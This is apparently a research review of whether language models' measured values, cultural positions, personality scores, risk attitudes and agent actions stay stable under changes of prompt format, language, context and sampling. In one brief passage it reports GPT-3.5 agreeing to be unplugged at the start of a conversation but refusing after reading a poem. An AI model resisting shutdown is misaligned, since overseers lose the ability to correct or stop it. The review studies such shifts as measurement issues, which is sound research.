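The best-known example of a disputed format concerns the value of human lives. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

Researchers calculated the figure in three steps from GPT-4o's many answers to a simple prompt; the model never said anything like it. The prompt described two outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes here were different numbers of people from different countries being saved from terminal illness.

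1. The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.
2. They gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, chosen so that the utilities predicted the model's choices as well as possible. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the predicted probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)). Φ is the function that turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, so equal averages give 50%.
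3. For each country, they fitted a curve relating utility to the number of people saved, N: utility = a × ln(N) + b. The exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two countries' curves give the same utility.

The last step can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. If two countries' curves have the same slope a and are a distance d apart, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). When d is 0.23, a slope of 1 gives a rate of about 1.3 lives in one country for one in the other, while a slope of 0.1 gives about ten for one. A low slope means that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's answers. An exchange rate of ten could therefore reflect either a strong preference between countries or a weak preference combined with a low slope.

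Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice was responsible. They asked GPT-4o whether it would save one person from one country or one person from another. They tested every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders, three times, at a temperature of 1. One version of the question had a four-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", and the other added a midpoint, "No preference".

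On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On the five-point scale, it answered "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same score. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the format largely created the preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that GPT-4o may deny such preferences "if asked outright", and they treat the pattern of its forced choices as evidence of values that the denial conceals, so on that view a "No preference" answer is another denial.

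Mazeika and colleagues also respond to the objection that a forced choice leaves no room for indifference. In the later version of their paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, they show that an undecided model tends to pick the same letter whichever way round the options appear. GPT-4o always chose A when the alternatives were $3,000 and a car, but when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same option in both orders. In close cases GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. Averaging over the two orders gives a 50–50 split, which is treated as indifference when the utilities are calculated. If GPT-4o had simply been picking a letter, countries would therefore have come out equal.

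This is a good argument that the ranking is not just a preference for one position, but it does not show how much the ranking matters. A respondent who likes two options equally may still choose the same one every time, and would readily answer "no preference" if that were an option.

The same version reports that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when the team translated the prompt into six other languages, rephrased the question, relabelled the options or added long software-engineering records. The evidence is high correlations between lists of utilities. But the outcomes in the paper's main list range from an asteroid strike to a gift of $10. Any sensible ranking would put these far apart, so the correlations could stay high even if small differences between nationalities disappeared.

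The conference version does not cite Khan and colleagues. But in online comments answering other critics, the lead author, Mazeika, narrowed the claim by conceding that there "isn't a single utility function in the models" and that letting a model reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to one for one. He also explained that the models were comparing two pieces of news about the world, and agreed that the team should have been clearer about whether choosing one outcome ruled out the other. A model that prefers one piece of news to another may not be willing to sacrifice ten people for one.

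Neither experiment shows what GPT-4o would do with a real decision. Khan and colleagues only compared one life with one life, so a neutral answer never meant passing up the chance to save more people. A more informative test would keep the neutral option and vary the numbers. A model that values all lives equally should choose ten people over one, whatever their nationalities, while a model with the published exchange rate should be close to indifferent between ten Americans and one Japanese person. If GPT-4o answered "No preference" there too, that would suggest it is reluctant to rank people at all, and the equal scores in the first test would be much weaker evidence that it values lives equally.

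### Reordering the options

In July 2026, Kamal and colleagues compared value questions with factual ones under the same prompt changes, which the studies so far had not done. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They took the factual questions from MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench, which tests knowledge about cultures, and the belief questions from the World Values Survey, ValueBench and the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a political map.

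The consistency ratio is the share of an item's prompt versions that receive its most common answer. It averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief questions. Consistency depended far more on the kind of prompt change than on whether the question was about facts or beliefs.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
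| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Averaged over all models and datasets, consistency was 0.407 when the options changed order and 0.913 under paraphrase. The order of the options and the layout account for about two thirds of the gap in consistency between the two kinds of question, and synonyms account for almost none of it. Belief answers therefore seem to depend more on how a question presents its options than on its wording.

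A preference for one position would explain a low score on reordering. A question with four options can be asked in four orders by moving whichever option is first to the end, three times, so that each option appears once in every position. The table shows two imaginary models, one that always picks the first option and one that always picks "Agree".

| Order of options, A to D | Always picks the first | Always picks "Agree" |
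|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree, Agree, Disagree, Strongly disagree | A, Strongly agree | B, Agree |
| Agree, Disagree, Strongly disagree, Strongly agree | A, Agree | A, Agree |
| Disagree, Strongly disagree, Strongly agree, Agree | A, Disagree | D, Agree |
| Strongly disagree, Strongly agree, Agree, Disagree | A, Strongly disagree | C, Agree |
| Consistency, counting the content | 0.25 | 1 |
| Consistency, counting the letters | 1 | 0.25 |

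The first model picks the same letter every time but expresses four different opinions. With four options and four orders, the lowest possible score is 0.25, and the 0.328 for belief questions is close to it. If a program counts content, this low score suggests a strong habit of choosing by position. If it counts letters, the scores swap, and the low score could come from models that held the same opinion throughout.

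Kamal and colleagues converted substitute labels back to the original letters. For reordered options, they say only that they tracked the correct answer "when one exists", but belief questions have no correct answer.

The factual score gives some reason to suspect that the program counted letters there too. An item's most common answer appears at least as often as its correct answer, so a model's consistency can't be lower than its accuracy. If the program counted content instead, the models got at most 48.5% of the factual questions right when the options changed order. That would be surprisingly poor, since even the small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested got about 80% of their four-option science questions right under ordinary prompts. Kamal and colleagues give no model sizes or versions, so very small models could also explain the score. Until someone rescores the answers, the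 0.407 is weak evidence that order is the main source of instability.

Even without the reordered prompts, answers to belief questions are less stable than answers to factual questions, with an average consistency of 0.86 compared with 0.91.

This pattern does not hold for every model family. The paper tests how strongly the kind of prompt change affects consistency on each dataset. For Gemma, Llama and Mistral, the test statistics are larger on all three belief datasets than on any factual one. For Qwen, the largest statistic is for ARC, a set of school science questions, and the smallest is for the Political Compass Test. The paper's main table of these results appears to cover all the models together, but its numbers are identical to those for Gemma, so it does not show the Qwen exception.

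## How much of a model's cultural position is measurement noise

Khan and colleagues found that option order and answer format can change which countries a model appears to resemble. Newer studies compare the size of these effects with the differences between models or countries that researchers want to detect.

### The cultural map

The best-known comparison uses the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places each country by its people's answers to ten survey questions. The questions cover happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national priorities and the qualities children should learn.

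A statistical method called principal component analysis condenses the ten answers into two scores, which set a position on the map. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and wellbeing. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. The two scores capture 39% of the variation in individual answers, so people at the same point on the map can still give quite different answers.

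In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI models the ten questions and compared the answers with those of 107 countries and territories. The version published in 2024 covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The prompt began "You are an average human being", and for every model except GPT-3 the team averaged the results over ten variants of that phrase, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

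The team then told the models which country they were born in and lived in. This brought GPT-4o closer to the survey answers for 71% of countries, GPT-4 for 78% and GPT-4-turbo for 81%. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan's answers fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

### Comparing noise with the differences between models

Ten near-synonyms for "average human being" are a mild test of stability. In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad published a harder one, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They gave the same ten questions to 12 models under 30 system prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). They also ran one of the prompts with ten random seeds. For each model and question, they calculated:

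noise-to-signal ratio = (seed variation + prompt variation) ÷ variation between models

The seed variation, the prompt variation and the variation between models are all standard deviations. The variation between models is the spread of their average answers to the question. If the three values are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2. When the ratio is above 1, running the question once isn't enough to reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

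The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with usable answers, and its median was 0.87. The table also gives each model's position under the neutral tone.

| Model | Self-expression score | Secular score | Median ratio | Questions with ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
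| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | none | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

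Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 map units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the data that Tao and colleagues used. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units.

All ten models that the researchers could place landed in the self-expression half of the map, including those developed in China. The researchers call this a replication of the Western lean, and it is one on the self-expression axis. But the original finding was that models resemble Protestant European countries, which are also strongly secular. Four of the ten models have negative secular scores, and two of the small Qwen models score so high on the secular axis that they fall outside the published plot.

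A high ratio is consistent with the lean towards self-expression, because the ratio compares models with one another. Suppose all the models score between 3 and 4 on an axis where Jordan scores −1. Noise of half a unit would make it hard to rank the models, but all of them would still be far from Jordan.

### What the ratio depends on

Nguyen and Ahmad added the two kinds of noise to get a cautious upper bound on the total. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, √(0.3² + 0.9²) is about 0.95, so the same measurements would pass the test instead of failing it. Using the upper bound makes a ratio below 1 more convincing and a ratio above 1 less convincing, and the other formula would probably produce fewer than 49 failures.

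The formula also counts some noise twice for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both ran at their default temperature throughout, so their prompt variation already includes sampling noise. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6's true ratios may be higher than reported, because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and the researchers ran the model in a way that made its seed variation zero on every question.

The ratio also depends on which models are in the group. If a tester replaced some of the 12 models with ones that resembled each other more, and the variation between models fell from 1.0 to 0.5, the ratio in the example would double to 2.4, though the model had not changed. Adding one model very different from the rest would lower the ratio and make all the others look more reliable.

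A question can therefore have a low ratio even if one model's answers are unstable. The question on homosexuality has a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because four models always chose 10 on its ten-point scale. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its first answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts. The changes were generally small, as the standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 points.

The ratio describes single answers, while a position on the map is usually an average over several prompts. If the errors are independent, averaging ten prompts divides the noise by √10, which would reduce 0.95 to 0.30. The positions that Tao and colleagues published are therefore more reliable than the ratios suggest. However, all ten of their prompts had the same neutral tone, and averaging can't remove an effect that all the prompts share. Both the friendly and the combative tone tended to push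 models towards self-expression and secular values, so a tester would need to vary the tone and publish the range of positions.

### Models that refuse to answer

Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, refused to answer the one on national pride. The researchers left these three model-question pairs out of the ratios. Counting a refusal as zero variation would have made the models look perfectly stable on questions they never answered.

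Leaving them out is a problem too, because both models are then missing from the map, and the finding that every model leans towards self-expression doesn't cover the only one built for Arabic speakers. The refused questions are also among those that separate countries most. As an illustration, the researchers filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the middle of the scale, which placed the model near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Arab country nearby. They don't treat this as its real position.

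Rewording a question to avoid refusals can add noise. AceGPT sometimes refused to answer one question in the survey's original wording, so the researchers first asked about "the role of God" instead. That version had the highest median ratio of the ten questions, at 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

### Evidence that values are stable

An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers wrote 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics with the help of GPT-4. They tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R on paraphrases, related questions, open-ended answers and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The larger models, with 34 billion parameters or more, were relatively consistent on all four, and at least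 as consistent as 165 human participants on paraphrases and related questions.

Moore and colleagues' comparison with people favours the models, because it uses the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no", whereas each person could give only one answer. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 40%, its most likely answer changes but it still counts as fairly consistent. A person who switches answers gets the worst possible score for that pair.

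Consistency also varied by topic. Llama 3 was almost perfectly consistent on women's rights but close to maximally inconsistent on euthanasia, and models were generally less consistent on controversial topics. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), an account of the research for general readers, Moore concludes that people shouldn't ascribe values to models on such topics. He adds that perfect consistency is often undesirable, because a model could instead represent a range of views.

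Didenko and colleagues published the GYROval benchmark, which has 224 scenarios, in September 2026. Each model gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for the share of its choices on the secular side and one for the share on the "emancipative" side, which favours personal freedom and equality over obedience. The researchers tested 11 of the 20 models in both English and Russian. The rank correlation between the two languages was 0.90 for emancipative scores and 0.79 for secular scores. On average, emancipative scores changed by about 0.03 between languages and secular scores by about 0.04.

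Models can keep the same ranking when their scores shift if the scores move together or if the shifts are small compared with the gaps between models. Suppose four models score 0.60, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.80 in English, and 0.63, 0.74, 0.73 and 0.83 in Russian. Every score has risen, but only the two middle models have swapped places. The shift doesn't matter to someone choosing between the lowest- and highest-scoring models, but it does matter to someone comparing the models with survey data from a country, because the country's score has not changed.

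Changing the model's role in the scenario had a larger effect than changing the language. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular side 57% of the time when acting as a person's agent and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, but T-Lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on emancipative values.

GYROval used one prompt template and one order of options, so it can't show whether the rankings would change if the prompt were reworded. The order is a particular concern because the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 items where a program could identify it. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore score higher in both languages. The team's small pilot found no substantial order effect, but its details are missing from the records.

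### Separating language from translation and wording

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, October 2026) found much less stable rankings. It tested political rather than cultural values, giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large the 62 statements of the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French. All five models scored on the economic left in every language, but switching from English to either Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models.

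On the economic axis, all four reversals between English and Spanish involved Mistral Large. It was the furthest right of the five models in English, at −4.9, and the furthest left in Spanish, at −6.6. The five English scores spanned 1.4 units, so a shift of 1.7 units took it past all the others. In GYROval, the scores of the 20 models spanned 0.29 of the scale, but language moved them by only a few hundredths. The two studies are therefore less contradictory than they seem, since a shift changes rankings more easily when the models' scores are close together.

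A difference between a model's Spanish and English results could also come from the questionnaire's official translation. To test this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used DeepL to retranslate the English questionnaire into Spanish and French. With the new translations, 12 of the 13 language differences that did not depend on a few statements kept their direction and remained robust, so the official translations were not the main cause.

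Paraphrasing had a greater effect. The team translated each questionnaire into German and back, which changed most of the wording but kept the original language. This eliminated GPT-3.5's economic difference between the languages, which had put it 2.1 units further right in Spanish than in English. Four of the five models now appeared clearly further left in Spanish. Much of the change probably came from the English version, since paraphrasing it alone moved four models 0.9 to 2.5 units to the right. Translation through German may also have altered what some statements meant.

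*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of language, model and wording on written passages. Eleven models wrote about 14 topics, such as immigration and AI regulation, in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. A classifier trained on the passages for and against then scored how close the neutral ones were to each side.

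Of the variation in these scores, 88% was among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. The other 12% was systematic. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, or about 7% of the total, and the choice of model accounted for 12% of it, or between 1% and 2% of the total.

Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the 88% to the wording of the prompts because the figure stayed the same at temperature 0. However, the prompts also asked for different genres and aspects of a topic, so an editorial on privacy and a report on economic effects could both count as neutral passages about AI regulation. Some of the variation is also probably classifier error, since the classifier had only 20 passages to learn from each time.

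The synonym test is easier to interpret. After correction for sampling noise, replacing a word such as "about" with "regarding" moved the neutral score by 0.163 units, nearly twice as much as changing the model (0.085). Changing the language moved it by 0.284, but part of that effect may come from the particular translation, because all the models read the same translated phrases.

### Naming a country in the prompt

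A prompt can name a country directly instead of only hinting at it through the language used. In July 2026, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested whether naming the country brings models closer to real survey answers, in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They measured the gap between the model's answer and the spread of human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt narrowed the gap compared with asking in English without naming a country. Negative figures mean that the gap widened.

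| Model | Local language only | "I am from ..." | "Answer as if you are from ..." | "How do you think someone from ... would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the gap from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. The gap can't reach zero, because the model gives one answer while the people in a country disagree. If they split evenly over four ordered options, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.33. The remaining gap therefore overstates how wrong the predictions were.

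The prediction prompt could probably be better. Like the other prompts, it ended by telling the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if unsure. The 21,008 responses work out to one per combination of question, country, model and prompt, so differences as small as Claude's may partly be noise. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, and it refused most often in Arabic.

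The gains were largest for questions about religion and for countries whose answers differ most from the models' defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt and India. They were small or negative for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern, with GPT-4o improving for Jordan and getting worse for Finland. The models seem to reproduce the broad contrasts between societies but exaggerate or miss the finer ones. They did poorly on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust in India than the survey found and failed to predict the high trust in China.

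### When a change with language is an error

A model asked how most people in Jordan would answer a question should make the same prediction in Arabic and English. If asked for a neutral summary of a debate, it should give one in every language, though the examples and institutions it mentions may reasonably differ.

Adapting an answer to the prompt's language is easier to defend when the user asks for advice that depends on local custom, such as how to decline a wedding invitation politely. Even then, a tester should check that the change is larger than the effect of paraphrasing within one language, appears again with a second translation, and brings the answer closer to the practice of the people concerned. A change that fails these checks is more likely to be noise.

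By the last of these standards, most of the changes caused by language alone do not look like adaptation. In the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, asking in another language moved the models' answers by an average of 0.105 to 0.137 on the 0-to-1 scale. Gemini's answers moved slightly closer to those of people who speak that language, but the other three models' answers moved further away.

The hardest case is when a user writes "I am from Jordan" and then asks whether divorce is ever justifiable. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the answer should change. A model could reasonably explain Jordanian law and common attitudes there. If it also changes its own stated view to match those attitudes, it treats the user as agreeing with the majority of their country, and many people do not.

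## Whether risk attitudes, personality scores and agents' actions stay stable

People who rely on a model usually care less about any single answer than about how the model tends to behave, such as whether it takes risks or backs down when a user disagrees. Researchers look for these tendencies in the model's answers to personality questionnaires, its choices in simulated situations, and records of the steps it takes when using tools.

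### The same questions after a different conversation

In a 2023 experiment, writing stories shifted GPT-3.5's moral answers. The researchers changed only the conversation before each question and kept its wording and answer options the same. They read the probability of each answer directly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. In one example, the model agreed to be unplugged when asked at the start of the conversation, but refused after a poem whose speaker faces the unknown with a pounding heart.

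The researchers also measured how much the probability of an answer typically differed between two conversations. This difference would average one third if the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. For some behaviours, the average answer hardly shifted because large changes on individual questions cancelled out. Answers about conscientiousness varied less in the models with more fine-tuning.

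Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, ran a similar test on newer models with much longer conversations. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of moral and safety questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 24.9%. These rates are hard to interpret as instability because a good argument is a legitimate reason to change a position. The team also chose safety questions on which two models disagreed, and positions on those are probably easier to shift than most.

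In another test, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Deleting the 200 sentences closest to each question's topic did not consistently reduce the shift, so the general outlook of the text may matter more than its arguments on the topic.

### Personality scores

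Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested personality scores with the PERSIST framework. They gave two standard questionnaires to 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. One questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated 71 statements, such as "Is talkative", from 1 to 5. The researchers used 250 random orders of the statements and 100 paraphrases of each statement, and collected more than two million responses. The temperature was 0 except in the reasoning experiments.

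The models rated one statement at a time with their earlier ratings still in the conversation, so changing the order of the statements changed the context in which a model rated each one. Like the 2023 experiment, this part of PERSIST tests the effect of the conversation, while the paraphrases test the effect of the wording.

Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the ratings of a statement had a standard deviation above 0.3. A model that rates a statement 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. An average standard deviation of 0.3 could also come from many ratings that stay fixed and a few that move by several points. A trait score averages about nine statements, so its standard deviation would be about 0.1 if the ratings varied independently. It could be larger if some orders shift several ratings together.

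Tosato and colleagues warn that ratings two or three standard deviations from the average could show up as sudden changes in behaviour when models are used. With a standard deviation of 0.3, such ratings differ from the average by less than one step on the scale. They also suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, but questionnaire ratings are weak evidence for that.

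Larger models varied less. This may be partly because their ratings were more extreme, and a rating of 5 cannot go higher. Keeping the earlier ratings in the conversation made models under 50 billion parameters more variable and larger ones less variable. Paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering in the larger models, but not significantly more in the smaller ones.

These comparisons included only four large models. With four observations, the test used can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so the published values below 0.01 must come from counting individual statements as separate observations. The results are good evidence about those four models but weak evidence about large models in general.

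Reasoning before each rating generally increased the variation, including in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, which the team added for this experiment. Reasoning often makes answers more consistent when a question has one right answer, but items like "Has an active imagination" don't have one. Some of the extra variation may also be sampling noise rather than sensitivity to the order, because the reasoning experiments ran at a temperature of 0.6 and a model that writes a long argument samples many more tokens before it gives a number. The models were usually more certain of the number after reasoning, probably because they had just written an argument for it.

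The variation fell when a model played a Buddhist monk and rose when it played a person with schizophrenia. Replacing statements that suit only people, such as "Is depressed, blue", with statements about a model's replies made no significant difference, so ill-suited statements are not the main cause of the variation.

### How a stable rule can give unstable answers

Suppose a model advises patients to go to the emergency department whenever it estimates their risk at 60 or more out of 100. If it estimates 58 under one wording of a case and 62 under another, its advice changes even though it applied the same rule both times.

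A different model might estimate 58 for both wordings but change its rule for acting on that estimate, sending the patient to the emergency department for only one of them.

A test that records only the advice can't distinguish these two models, which need different remedies. A clearer description of the symptoms might steady the first model's estimate but wouldn't help the second, whose estimate is already steady.

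Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, recorded the estimate and the decision separately. Six models and 100 people did three tasks:

- **Drone navigation:** The model flies a drone across a grid with obstacles and a hidden sideways wind, then rates how dangerous the flight was. The decision is how far it corrects for the wind instead of pressing forward.
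- **Medical triage:** The model follows a simulated patient whose vital signs change, rates the patient's risk, and assigns one of five levels of urgency.
- **Investment:** The model sees the recent prices of three assets, rates the risk in the market, and divides its money between them. The decision is mainly how much goes into the most volatile asset.

The risk ratings run from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5).

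They first ran each model 30 times under each of three identical conditions per task, in a new conversation each time. Each cell in the table gives the figures for drone navigation, triage and investment, in that order. The spread is the standard deviation of the risk ratings as a percentage of their average. The next column gives the share of runs with similar risk ratings that had the most common decision. The ranks, where 1 is the most cautious, come from a separate set of 100 varied trials per task.

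| Model | Spread of risk ratings (%) | Same decision at similar ratings (%) | Rank for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.5 | 99, 100, 100 | 1, 2, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.1, 1.0, 8.0 | 100, 100, 86 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.7, 3.5, 8.9 | 94, 100, 70 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 51.6, 7.6, 1.5 | 100, 93, 96 | 4, 5, 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7, 4.3, 6.3 | 89, 91, 83 | 5, 6, 6 |
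| Grok 4 | 24.3, 12.1, 12.0 | 78, 66, 97 | 6, 1, 1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly stable in both its ratings and its decisions. Qwen3 Max gave very different danger ratings to identical drone conditions but always made the same decision at similar ratings. Grok 4 had the least stable decision rule in triage, where a third of its decisions differed from its most common decision at a similar level of risk.

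A high figure in the decision column does not prove that a model responds to risk, because a model that always made the same decision would score 100%. The varied trials address this. For each model and task, the team fitted a curve that predicts the decision from the risk rating:

logit P(decision ≤ k) = θₖ − βx

Here x is the risk rating divided by 100, k is one of the decision categories from 1 to 4, and θₖ sets the boundary above that category. The logit turns a probability into log-odds. The slope β was negative for every model and task, so decisions became more cautious as the rated risk rose.

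The model's risk attitude is the average height of its curve over all ratings from 0 to 1. A low value means the model makes cautious decisions at a given level of perceived risk, so a model doesn't count as cautious just because it rates every situation as risky. The value is partly a guess, because the curve covers ratings the model may never have given.

### Which models kept their attitude across tasks

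Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the most cautious to GPT-5.2 as the most aggressive. Grok 4 was the most aggressive of the six when piloting a drone but the most cautious in triage and investment.

Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks (Kendall's W of 1, p = 0.017) after leaving out Grok 4. With all six models, W falls to 0.62, calculated from the published ranks. The order shared by the other five models is unlikely to be a coincidence, although leaving out the one model that doesn't fit would normally be a reason for suspicion. Five models in random order would match across three tasks only once in 14,400 tries, or at most about once in 2,400 after allowing for the choice of which model to drop. Grok 4 still shows that one can't assume a given model has a general attitude to risk.

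The models' sensitivity to changes in perceived risk did not carry over between tasks in the same way. A model could be more cautious than other models in both triage and investment, yet react sharply to a small rise in perceived risk in only one of them.

The drone task separates estimate from decision least clearly. The model rated the danger after the flight, when it had already reviewed its own collisions, so the rating can't have guided its moves. The study repeated identical conditions and varied the situations, but did not reword the prompts. Answer format changed the results of cultural value surveys considerably, so we can't assume that the same order would appear under different instructions.

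The six models' attitudes covered a narrower range than those of the 100 people. Sun and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, which they suggest averages out human preferences. But six randomly chosen people would probably also cover a narrower range than 100, and the study didn't test any models without alignment training.

### Different actions on identical inputs

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested four models as agents on 200 questions that each required facts from more than one passage. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text, or finish with an answer. Each model tried every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

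On average, ten runs on the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Much of this variation is sampling noise. In a smaller test with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro always repeated the same sequence at temperature 0, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 sequences and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. Different sequences can also lead to the same answer. The variation doesn't matter much when the agent only looks things up, but it would if some of the actions deleted files or sent messages.

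Mehta called a question consistent for a model if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences, and inconsistent if they followed at least four. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on consistent questions and 41% to 65% on inconsistent ones.

Differences in question difficulty could produce such a gap by themselves. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, whether or not its runs agree. If 90% of the questions on which its runs agree are easy, but only half of those on which they disagree are, its accuracy will be 87.5% on the first group and 57.5% on the second. Hard questions also tend to need more steps, which gives the runs more chances to diverge.

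To check this, Mehta sorted the questions by the four models' average accuracy into 132 easy, 32 medium and 36 hard. The table gives accuracy on consistent questions minus accuracy on inconsistent ones, in percentage points. In the last column, answers to the hard questions are rescored by the words they share with the reference answer.

| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, rescored |
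|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 | 8.9 |

Question difficulty explains much of the gap, and nearly all of it for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The adjustment for difficulty may be slightly too large, because the difficulty ratings depend partly on the model's own errors. Using only the other three models to rate difficulty would avoid this.

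On the hard questions, three of the four models were less accurate when their runs were consistent. This reversal came from the original scoring, which accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. It rejected "Pasek and Paul", for example, because the reference was "Pasek & Paul". When correct answers are rejected like this, the question looks hard for every model, and a model that answers it correctly every time is counted as consistently wrong. After rescoring, all four models were more accurate when their runs were consistent, though some of these differences are based on very few questions. Llama had only nine hard questions with consistent runs.

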